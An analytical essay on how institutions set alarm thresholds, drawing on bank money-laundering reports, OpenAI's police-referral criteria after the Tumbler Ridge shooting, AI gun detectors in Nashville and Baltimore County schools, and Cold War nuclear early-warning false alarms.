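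The following figures are invented, but they satisfy the model's equations. Suppose 10 per cent of transfers are money laundering and the bank's signal is correct 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that, given the cost of investigating, the government's best probability of uncovering the truth about a transfer equals the probability that the transfer is laundering.

| | Bank reports only high signals | Bank reports everything |
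|---|---|---|
| Probability that a reported transfer is laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Probability that an unreported transfer is laundering | 1.2% | No unreported transfers |
| Share of laundering that the government prosecutes | 45% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, the government learns nothing about any transfer from the bank's reports. It prosecutes 10 per cent of laundering, the same share as if the bank had filed none. Society is worse off than it would be without fines, because the bank still pays for monitoring and paperwork.

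Fines that are too low also fail, because the bank then saves money by not monitoring. If monitoring a transfer costs as much as filing a report, the fines that work in this example are between about 1,100 and 6,700 times that cost. At $100 per report, that is roughly $108,000 to $672,000. If monitoring costs more than 7.2 times as much as filing, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything.

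Takáts draws two conclusions from this that regulators might find strange. He suggests charging banks a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative and the bank doesn't otherwise bear that loss. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes harder, which raises $I_0$, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught and a smaller fine gives it the same incentive to report. On this reasoning, the higher fines that followed the USA Patriot Act of 2001 were a mistake.

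His evidence is a set of US trends. In the decade before he wrote, fines rose, banks filed more reports, and prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. Regulators had also begun to complain of "defensive filing", in which banks report to protect themselves. These trends fit the model, but much else changed in US law enforcement after the attacks of September 2001, and national totals cannot isolate the effect of fines.

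Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used better data to compare banks' reporting before and after inspections. Their Italian records allowed them to measure the quality of reports as well as the number. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities followed it with some intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. A rise in reports under pressure is therefore not enough to prove that banks are crying wolf. The finding is still compatible with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point, because the Italian banks may not have reached that point.

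FinCEN counted about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year. Takáts cites a FinCEN figure of half an hour to three hours per report. At that rate, banks would have spent between 2.3 million and 13.8 million hours on them. To judge whether the banks' threshold is too low, we would also need to know how many of those reports helped an investigation.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

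Takáts assumes that nobody can reconstruct a bank's suspicion about a transfer afterwards, so the authorities judge the bank by how the transfer turned out. A chatbot company can keep the conversation that made it suspicious, so outsiders could in principle check whether its decision about reporting the user was reasonable at the time. OpenAI had to explain such a decision to the Canadian government in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

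O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the events in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack. Staff then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referral.

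The automated detector flagged the account about eight months before the shooting. At the next stage, people applied a stricter test and missed the threat. A lower threshold in the software would therefore have made no difference for this account.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had changed its criteria for referring users. The June decision had depended on evidence of planning. Under the revised criteria, staff can refer a user whose conversations indicate a risk of imminent violence even if the user never discusses a target, a means or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it now. Both versions use the words "imminent" and "credible", so the main change is in what staff accept as evidence of imminence.

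O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter. The shooting happened earlier in the same month as the letter, so OpenAI must have begun the revision for other reasons, which she does not give. Public blame more plausibly explains the letter's further commitments, which she presents as a response to a meeting with Canadian ministers that week. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reassessment of the thresholds in its automated systems. O'Leary does not say whether those thresholds should go up or down.

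Two other details in the letter matter for anyone who plans to lower a threshold. The new criteria did not help with the old case, because OpenAI had already closed the account under the earlier test. O'Leary mentions no review of accounts that staff had banned but not referred. Those accounts would have been the easiest place to look for misses, because staff had already judged the users dangerous enough to ban. The ban also did not keep the attacker out, because the attacker had a second account. OpenAI has a system to catch people who return, but it found that account only after the attacker's name became public.

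OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post from April, describes the process more fully. Software scans conversations for signs of violence, and trained reviewers read the flagged ones in context. They can dismiss a case, ban the user or escalate. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The post does not include the criteria or any error rates.

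OpenAI also faces a lawsuit in British Columbia over the shooting. If courts hold companies liable for failing to refer a user, misses will cost them money, as they did for the banks that were fined, and companies will probably refer more people. The reported backlog in OpenAI's reviews could then get worse, and reviewers could read correct flags too late to act on them.

### What 200 referrals can and cannot show

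On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not disclose the number of referrals in any earlier quarter, the countries involved, the number of arrests or the number of users from whom the cases came. Without an earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the revised criteria increased referrals.

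O'Leary mentions hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals is at most about one user in a million. To judge whether the threshold is high, an outsider would need several other numbers, including how many serious cases reviewers examined. They would have referred half the cases if they examined 400, but only 1 in 200 if they examined 40,000.

| Question | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| How often is a referral justified? | What police found in each referred case |
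| How many threats does the company miss? | Users who attempted or committed violence without a referral |
| How many harmless people does it refer? | Referrals that police judged groundless, and the number of harmless users |
| Did the threshold move? | Flags, bans, escalations and referrals before and after the revision |

Even the first row is hard to fill in. If officers visit someone and no attack follows, the referral may have been a false alarm or may have prevented an attack. Police could still sort cases by what they found, such as a weapon, a written plan or nothing.

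OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One was about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. According to Rijo, the man was released on 13 August after 54 days in detention, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI made the referral before the quarter it was supposed to illustrate.

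The man denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client typed, not ChatGPT's replies. A violent message can mean different things depending on whether the user was planning an attack or continuing a story the chatbot had helped write. The problem is similar in Takáts's model, where a report loses value because the government cannot see what made the bank suspicious.

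OpenAI does publish exact counts of its reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. For violence, OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing the numbers of bans or referrals by country.

### Privacy and a lower threshold for referral

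People write to ChatGPT about violence in fiction, history, politics and their own lives, and most of them have no intention of hurting anyone. ChatGPT has so many users that even a very low false-alarm rate affects a lot of people. If the company wrongly referred 1 harmless user in 100,000, police would receive 2,000 names for every 200 million users. Some would be people in distress who had confided in a chatbot because they did not want to involve anyone else. A visit from armed officers could harm them, and knowing it might happen could stop others from writing about their troubles.

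The objection applies differently to the two thresholds, which partly answers it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, staff had already reviewed and banned the account before they decided not to refer it to the police. With a lower threshold for referring banned users, the police would see more conversations, but OpenAI's reviewers would not. With a lower threshold in the automated system, both would see more, including conversations from many people whom no human had yet found suspicious.

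The company can also take milder steps, such as directing a user to a local helpline. It says it may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, without showing them the conversations. In April it was preparing a similar feature for adults, who would choose a trusted contact. These measures suit users who may harm themselves better than users who plan to harm others. OpenAI lets people appeal against a ban but describes no appeal against a referral, which a person may not learn about until the police arrive.

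On balance, the case for lowering the threshold is strongest for accounts that staff have already banned for violence, but its strength depends on how many there are. Police could reasonably look at most of them if OpenAI bans a few hundred such users each quarter, but if it bans 50,000, police would get far more cases than they could investigate, and nearly all would be false alarms.

### The missed gun at Antioch High School

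Nashville's school district agreed to a two-year, $1 million contract for Omnilert's gun detection software in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. The software raised no alarm during the Antioch shooting of 22 January 2025, and a district spokesman told reporters that the gunman had been too far from the camera. "There's no foolproof solution for any of this," he said, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

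In WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert said its software "did not malfunction in any way" and was not present in the area of the shooting because of where the district had chosen to install it. The company also said the system raised an alert for the guns of police officers who came to the school. If this is right, the software could recognise a gun when one was in view.

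The district responded by adding a different detector. Workers began installing weapons scanners from another company, Evolv, two days after the shooting, and students walked through them when classes resumed the following Tuesday, according to Campus Safety's *Shooting Prompts Changes to Antioch High School Security* (2025). The district later approved extending weapons detection to all its high schools. The scanners check people as they enter and can detect a gun inside a bag, which a camera cannot do.

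They also raise many more false alarms. Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, uses Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30 per cent of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert, nearly always for things like laptops and drink containers. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or some 750,000 in a 180-day school year. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and, by the time of the report, one BB gun in the current one.

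A school official there argued that the scanners seemed to be a deterrent because they turned up so few weapons. They may be, but the district would also find few weapons if few people would have brought one in anyway, or if the scanners had missed some. The US Federal Trade Commission has alleged that Evolv's scanners missed weapons in schools. The high false-alarm rate is easier to defend. A false alarm at the door usually leads to a bag search, which is far less harmful than a police response, so the cost rule allows a much lower threshold there than for an alert that could summon armed officers.

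Antonyous Henin, who was injured in the shooting, sued Omnilert and the firm that installed its software on 1 May 2026. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, he claims that Omnilert advertised its product as able to detect firearms "before a shot is fired", and that after the shooting it deleted phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. No court has ruled on these claims, but if he is right, the miss led Omnilert to change how it described its product.

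### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Nine months later, the same company's software produced the opposite error in Baltimore County. The first patrol arrived 17 minutes after safety staff had cancelled the alert, according to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools.

The police had the information they needed to stop this. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* reports that, according to the inspector general's findings, a police representative had helped to cancel the alert, and 10 of the 15 people who received the notification worked for the police. But the cancellation went out through the alert system, while the principal's warning reached the precinct in a call from the school's officer, who made it because the school day had ended. The students also claim that the officers who came had the picture and did not examine it before drawing their guns, according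 to WMAR-2 News.

Omnilert said that the system had operated as designed. In a statement carried by CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, it explained that the image closely resembled a gun, that its staff had verified it and forwarded it "within seconds", and that its own involvement ended when the school system marked the event as resolved. Speed is a large part of what the company offers. Its chief executive told CNN after the Antioch shooting that the technology usually starts an emergency response in less than 20 seconds, according to ABC 17 News. A reviewer with a few seconds to judge an unclear picture will tend to pass it on, especially if the customer has its own reviewers.

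A company spokesperson said the lighting on the crisp packet had made it look like a gun, but the inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand. If the inspector general is right, training the software on pictures of shiny packets would do little to prevent similar false alarms.

The inspector general also found weaknesses in the training. The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the software on, but it could produce no attendance records. It had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training. The inspector general also found that the district loses control of an alert once the police become involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive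 alerts, have recipients use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train executives and police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained administrators and police partners in November.

None of these measures changes the score at which the software sends an image for review. Leaving it unchanged is defensible, because the safety office cleared the image in two minutes and the harm came from what happened next. But each alert gives staff another chance to make a mistake. If there are 12 false alarms a day, as the students' lawyer claims, a procedure that fails once in 4,000 alerts will fail about once a year. A higher threshold would produce fewer alerts but would miss more guns that are hard to see.

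The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyses moving objects and ignores a person's race. Taki Allen's grandfather does not accept this. The finding is based on what the software is built to look for and does not show that its errors fall equally on all students. Testing that would require comparing false-alarm rates for students with different skin tones under the same lighting. He also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer because it concerns a person's decision.

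The four students are suing the school system, the police and Omnilert for damages, and they want the court to stop the district using the software until it improves its training and protocols. Omnilert apologised for what happened to them and repeated that a cancelled alert has to stay cancelled. The district told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). It will soon have to decide whether to renew its three-year, $2.6 million contract, which ends in 2027.

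### Which error each institution had to answer for

| Institution | Error that brought the blame | What changed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Misses | Banks filed more reports | Fell, according to Takáts |
| OpenAI | Miss | Referral criteria, expert advice and police contacts | Fell for referrals to police; under periodic review for automated flags |
| Nashville schools | Miss | New scanners at the doors | No announced change for the cameras |
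| Baltimore County schools | False alarm | Training, reminders and lines of communication | No announced change |

Four famous cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that blame changes a threshold when an institution had information about a suspect and decided not to pass it on. The banks and OpenAI did this, so their critics could point to the decision and demand a different one. In Nashville the gun was not visible to the software, and in Baltimore County the safety staff made the right decision, so critics in both places had better targets than the threshold.

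Thresholds also depend on which errors people hear about. The Tumbler Ridge shooting was news across Canada, whereas a person whom OpenAI wrongly refers may tell only a lawyer. The Kenwood error became public because body-worn cameras recorded officers pointing guns at teenagers. If the same image had led to a quiet phone call, it would have been one of thousands of cancelled alerts. A company that hears mostly about its misses will keep lowering its threshold even if its false alarms do more harm in total. The same imbalance can affect individuals. The principal at Kenwood may have felt it when she had a picture of what looked like a gun and could not reach the safety staff.

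Omnilert defended itself after the Antioch error by pointing to the district's choice of cameras, and after the Kenwood error by pointing to people who acted on a cancelled alert. Both defences may be correct, but they leave the company with little reason to raise its threshold, because a missed gun could ruin its reputation while its customers' staff do most of the work of clearing false alarms.

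The Kenwood lawsuit could change that. If a court makes Omnilert pay for a false alarm, the company will have a financial reason to weigh false alarms against misses, which is what Takáts wanted to achieve by charging banks for reports. If only the school system and the police have to pay, they will have a reason to improve their procedures, but Omnilert will have no new reason to reconsider when its software raises an alarm.

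## How does nuclear early warning handle errors when both kinds could be catastrophic?

A false alarm from a missile-warning system could lead a government to fire nuclear weapons at a country that has not attacked, and that country would probably fire back. Missing a real attack could also be catastrophic, because the government might lose its missiles or leaders before it could respond. The United States and the Soviet Union both handled this by separating the alarm from the decision to act on it, so that a sensitive detector could sound often without causing a launch.

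### Why planners feared a miss

Once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, US planners worried that a surprise attack would destroy American missiles in their silos. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, told President Eisenhower that sensors that could detect a launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before it lost them. Firing after the sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands is called launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, traces the idea from that briefing into the US war plan of the late 1970s.

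Launch on warning turns the fear of a miss into a deadline. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice. A 1975 study found that American missiles would need about seven minutes after the president's decision to reach a high altitude. On those figures, officers would have had eight minutes to check the warning, reach the president and get an answer. Satellites later added some time, but submarines close to the coast took it away again. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use these estimates of the time left for a decision, which they take from a study of the 1980s:

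| Country under attack | Land-based missiles | Missiles from nearby submarines |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 minutes (range 15 to 25.5) | 3 minutes (range 0 to 5.5) |
| Russia | 16 minutes (range 9 to 23) | About 0 minutes (range 0 to 1) |

Officials objected to launch on warning from the start. In 1960, staff of the National Security Council pointed out that a president could recall bombers but not missiles, so it was essential not to launch them on a false warning. William Odom, a White House official, argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to rely on and that the American missiles would only hit empty Soviet silos. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, supported launch on warning because it made an attack on American silos less attractive to Moscow. Under President Reagan, US policy was to leave Soviet planners uncertain about launch on warning,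 but not to rely on it irrevocably.

The cost rule helps to explain the disagreement. If most of a country's weapons would survive a first strike, it can still retaliate after failing to detect the attack, so it can wait for stronger evidence before it launches. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary in the early 1960s, reasoned similarly when he judged that hardened silos made early warning less important. According to one witness, he said that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived.

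### A sensitive detector and a cautious decision

In October 1980, after a series of false alarms, US senators Hart and Goldwater described the American warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine and compared it with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground could look similar. The senators wrote that the detectors had to be sensitive enough not to miss any launch without flooding the system with irrelevant information, and that finding this balance was "a continuing problem".

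People then evaluate the detections in up to three conference calls. Each call brings in more senior people than the last.

| Conference | Who takes part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at four command posts | 3,703 routine, and 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
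| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | 0 |

None of the 147 possible threats over those 18 months was an attack, so the detector's predictive value for nuclear war was zero. Its threshold could still have been correct, because an unnecessary call between duty officers does little harm. The threshold for waking the president has to be much higher, and the threshold for launching missiles higher still.

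### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The main safeguard between detection and decision is a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then track the missile itself. A reflection that triggers a heat sensor should not show up on radar as a missile.

Suppose each sensor catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly reports 1 per cent of harmless events, and that their errors are independent.

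| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 95% | 1% |
| Both must report | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% |
| Either is enough | 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75% | 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99% |

Requiring both sensors to trigger before raising an alarm cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 but nearly doubles the share of attacks missed, from 5 to 9.75 per cent. Raising an alarm when either sensor triggers nearly eliminates missed attacks but doubles the false alarms.

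Even confirmed warnings can be mostly false if attacks are rare enough. If one suspicious event in a million is an attack, a report from both sensors raises the probability of an attack to only about 0.9 per cent. If one in a thousand is an attack, as might be the case in a severe crisis, the same report raises it to 90 per cent. An officer who asks whether an attack is plausible this week is therefore using information that the sensors do not provide.

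The calculation depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that one harmless event in 1,000 triggers a fault that makes both sensors appear to report an attack, perhaps because one computer processes both sets of data. The false-alarm rate under the stricter rule then rises from 0.01 to about 0.11 per cent. Adding a third or fourth sensor to the same computer could not bring the rate below 0.1 per cent.

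### What changes in a crisis

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a prominent critic of launch on warning, described how the American rules changed when tensions rose. According to his account, as reported by Barrett and colleagues, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which assesses the warnings, gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Any two of the three justified a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, the intelligence would already suggest that an attack was likely, so a warning from either satellites or radars would be enough.

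In the example above, this moves the system from requiring both sensors to accepting either, which makes the false-alarm rate 199 times as high. Some relaxation is reasonable because an attack is more likely in a crisis. But the intelligence does not confirm that the satellite has seen a missile, since it would be the same if the satellite had seen a reflection.

NORAD also worried that saboteurs might blind a sensor just before an attack. In a crisis, according to Blair, it would therefore treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack. This makes sense only if a coming attack makes an outage much more likely than ordinary part failures alone would. If officers applied both crisis rules, high tension and a broken radar could produce a high-confidence warning even though no sensor had reported a missile.

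### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally fed test data into NORAD's live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. The data simulated a mass attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the warning appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local fault. But all four displays were repeating the same error, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack.

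Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off without the president aboard. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and the leaders assessing the threat decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

The alarm reached the second of the three conferences. According to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), defence officials told the press the next day that staff had been sceptical and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top officials. In a more dramatic account, retold by the National Security Archive, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that the warning was false. Odom's notes from the time raise doubts about whether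 Brzezinski received a call about the warning that night.

Soviet leaders read reports of the incident and complained to Washington. American commanders saw the alert as a way to protect their forces, but the Soviets could have seen the readying of bombers and missiles as preparation for an attack.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had detected nothing, but SAC's duty controller still ordered the bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. The display then cleared, but soon showed land-based missiles. After that, the Pentagon's display began to show submarine-launched missiles.

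Hart and Goldwater write that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Officers rejected the data because the direct feeds from the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and command posts were seeing different things. In this respect, a chip that produced random numbers was less dangerous than the realistic exercise data of the previous November.

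The Pentagon's duty officer still escalated the incident to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say this was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered measures to protect the forces, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction from declassified documents, finds the senators' explanation too generous. NORAD had declared all clear about three minutes after the first false reading, yet the alert lasted 33 minutes.

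The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

An earlier sign of the fault had come on 28 May, when displays at two command posts briefly showed thousands of missiles. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. After the alarm of 3 June, it ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the error, and on 6 June the false missiles appeared again. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The alarm stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference, according to a White House memo from the same day, *Another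 False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of its outgoing warnings. SAC had required its duty officer to alert crews on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force had set up a separate $16 million test facility so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system.

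Two of the four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months followed real events, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The other two followed errors in the computer and communications systems. Neither better satellites nor a higher threshold for detecting missiles would have prevented those errors.

### How close were these alarms to war?

Official accounts differ on how dangerous the false warnings were. In 1981 GAO wrote that they "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable step. In a memo that Time later reported, Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action based on ambiguous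 computer information.

GAO differs from Hart, Goldwater and Brown partly because they were judging different things. GAO was concerned with forces that reacted too early, and bomber crews did start their engines. Hart, Goldwater and Brown were concerned with a launch, which would have required a further conference that nobody called. Their evidence on that narrower question is good for June 1980, since the direct feeds were blank throughout.

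Brown's "no chance" is harder to accept as a general claim. He had supported an option to launch before any warhead landed, and a president who used it would have to act on computer reports. The decision would then depend on whether the information looked ambiguous at the time, and for several minutes in November 1979 it looked like a full-scale attack. The record also comes from a period without a severe crisis, when officers had good reason to doubt what they saw.

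Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite error, and asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. Procedures that make officers suspicious of odd displays protect against false alarms, but an enemy might exploit the confusion.

### Petrov and the Soviet false alarm of September 1983

The best-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the command centre for the early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The system had been in service for nine months. A computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack".

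Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. Operators also looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors and saw no missiles. Petrov reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. By his own account, he doubted the United States would attack without warning, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew the system was new and produced false alarms. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

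According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and it appears to have reached the General Staff. Petrov added his assessment, which went up the same chain, but he did not hold back the alarm. This is less dramatic than the popular account, in which he defied protocol and prevented a nuclear war.

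According to Podvig, the Soviet missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the General Staff believed a warning, it would set up a call between the country's leaders, who could send a "preliminary command". This connected the system so that a launch order could pass through it, but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

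Soviet planners could wait before launching because they expected enough weapons to survive. One document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The Soviet Union had less to gain from launching early and less warning time to do so. Under the cost rule, both are reasons to require stronger evidence before launching.

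Podvig concludes that the danger in 1983 is "somewhat exaggerated". He finds no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to treat the alarm as real, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false even without Petrov. Other cases support him. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site ran a training programme for a visiting official without telling his superiors. Its simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff as an alarm, and the army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

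Podvig's case is limited by its sources. Hardly any Soviet documents about such incidents are available, so he relies mostly on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. The lack of evidence that generals took the alarm seriously is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans as the warning systems improved. If he was right about 1983, Petrov's report mattered more than Podvig allows. Even on Podvig's account, a preliminary command would have removed one of the barriers to a launch during a very tense autumn. The evidence supports the view that Petrov's judgement was correct and useful, but not that he alone prevented a war.

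In interviews years later, Petrov said that his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log up to date during the alarm. That account does not fit the story that the army punished him for disobeying orders. He received no reward, and he thought this was because the false alarm had embarrassed the commanders and scientists responsible for the satellite system, and rewarding him would have meant punishing them. This is his view of their motives, but if he was right, his case shows how an institution can discourage people from exposing a faulty detector even when they are correct.

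### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. Norway had announced the launch in advance, which would have explained the signal, but the message probably never reached the radar's operators.

President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for sending the preliminary command, to talk to his military leaders. Many accounts therefore treat the incident as the only time a false alarm brought a leader close to deciding to launch. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the suitcase during the incident. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin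 the day after the launch.

### Estimating the probability of an accidental war

Barrett and colleagues tried to put a number on the danger that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must happen together for a disaster to occur. A false alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it up to the country's leader, and the leader has to decide to launch. For each kind of false alarm $i$, they multiply its yearly rate $x_i$ by the probabilities $p_{ij}$ that each later safeguard fails, and then add up the results:

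$$x = \sum_i x_i \prod_j p_{ij}, \qquad P(\text{war within a year}) = 1 - e^{-x}$$

The model also includes nuclear terrorism that resembles a missile attack, but this contributes little to the total. These are the most important inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Alarms that lead to a missile display conference | 43 to 255 a year in each country |
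| Alarms that reach a threat assessment conference | 0 or 2 a year |
| Average time to resolve a lower-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
| Probability that a leader launches on a serious false alarm, in calm times | 0 to 100%, average 33% |
| The same probability in a crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% |

In the model, a lower-level alarm during a crisis counts as serious if officers fail to resolve it within the decision time. If that time is $w$ minutes and officers take $y$ minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the probability of this is $e^{-w/y}$. At the most likely values for the United States, the probability is about 0.3 per cent for an apparent attack by land-based missiles but 40 per cent for one by submarines. This is why moving each side's submarines away from the other's coasts reduces the model's estimate of the risk so much.

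The model's average estimate is a 2 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war each year, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent interval of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent. Crises therefore account for about half of the average estimate, even though the model assumes they are rare.

The interval is more informative than the average because the result depends heavily on the probability that a leader would launch, and there is almost no evidence about that probability. The model first treats every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. For calm times, it adjusts this with a single case in which a leader did not launch, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and the average falls to 33 per cent. If Podvig is right that the alarm never led Yeltsin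 to consider a launch, the model loses this case and the average returns to 50 per cent, so the estimated risk rises even though the incident was less serious.

Decades without a nuclear war do not establish how likely one is. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one give statistical grounds for rejecting an annual probability above 8 per cent. But the chance of getting through 37 years without a war is still about 47 per cent if the annual probability is 2 per cent. It is 99 per cent if the annual probability is 0.02 per cent, so the record is only about twice as likely at the lower figure.

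The model also assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Moscow would wait for nuclear explosions before launching, the risk on the Russian side is much lower than the model estimates. The paper advises giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to specific values. The model is more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk, such as moving submarines, than for estimating how large the risk is.

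### Russia's doctrine and artificial intelligence

Russia now openly reserves the right to launch on warning. Under the doctrine it published in 2020, it may use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking its territory or its allies. In 2024 it added reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which also covers aircraft and cruise missiles. Neither text explicitly requires the attack to be nuclear or defines "reliable", so the doctrine specifies the kind of evidence Russia would act on but not the threshold that evidence must meet.

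Podvig thinks Russia may have written this partly to make attackers uncertain, and that its basic procedures may not have changed. The reasons for waiting in Soviet times still apply. But he warns that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. The 2024 wording could add to the problem because it defines the threat more broadly, so the system could mistake more harmless events for an attack. Large numbers of aircraft, for example, can take off for many reasons.

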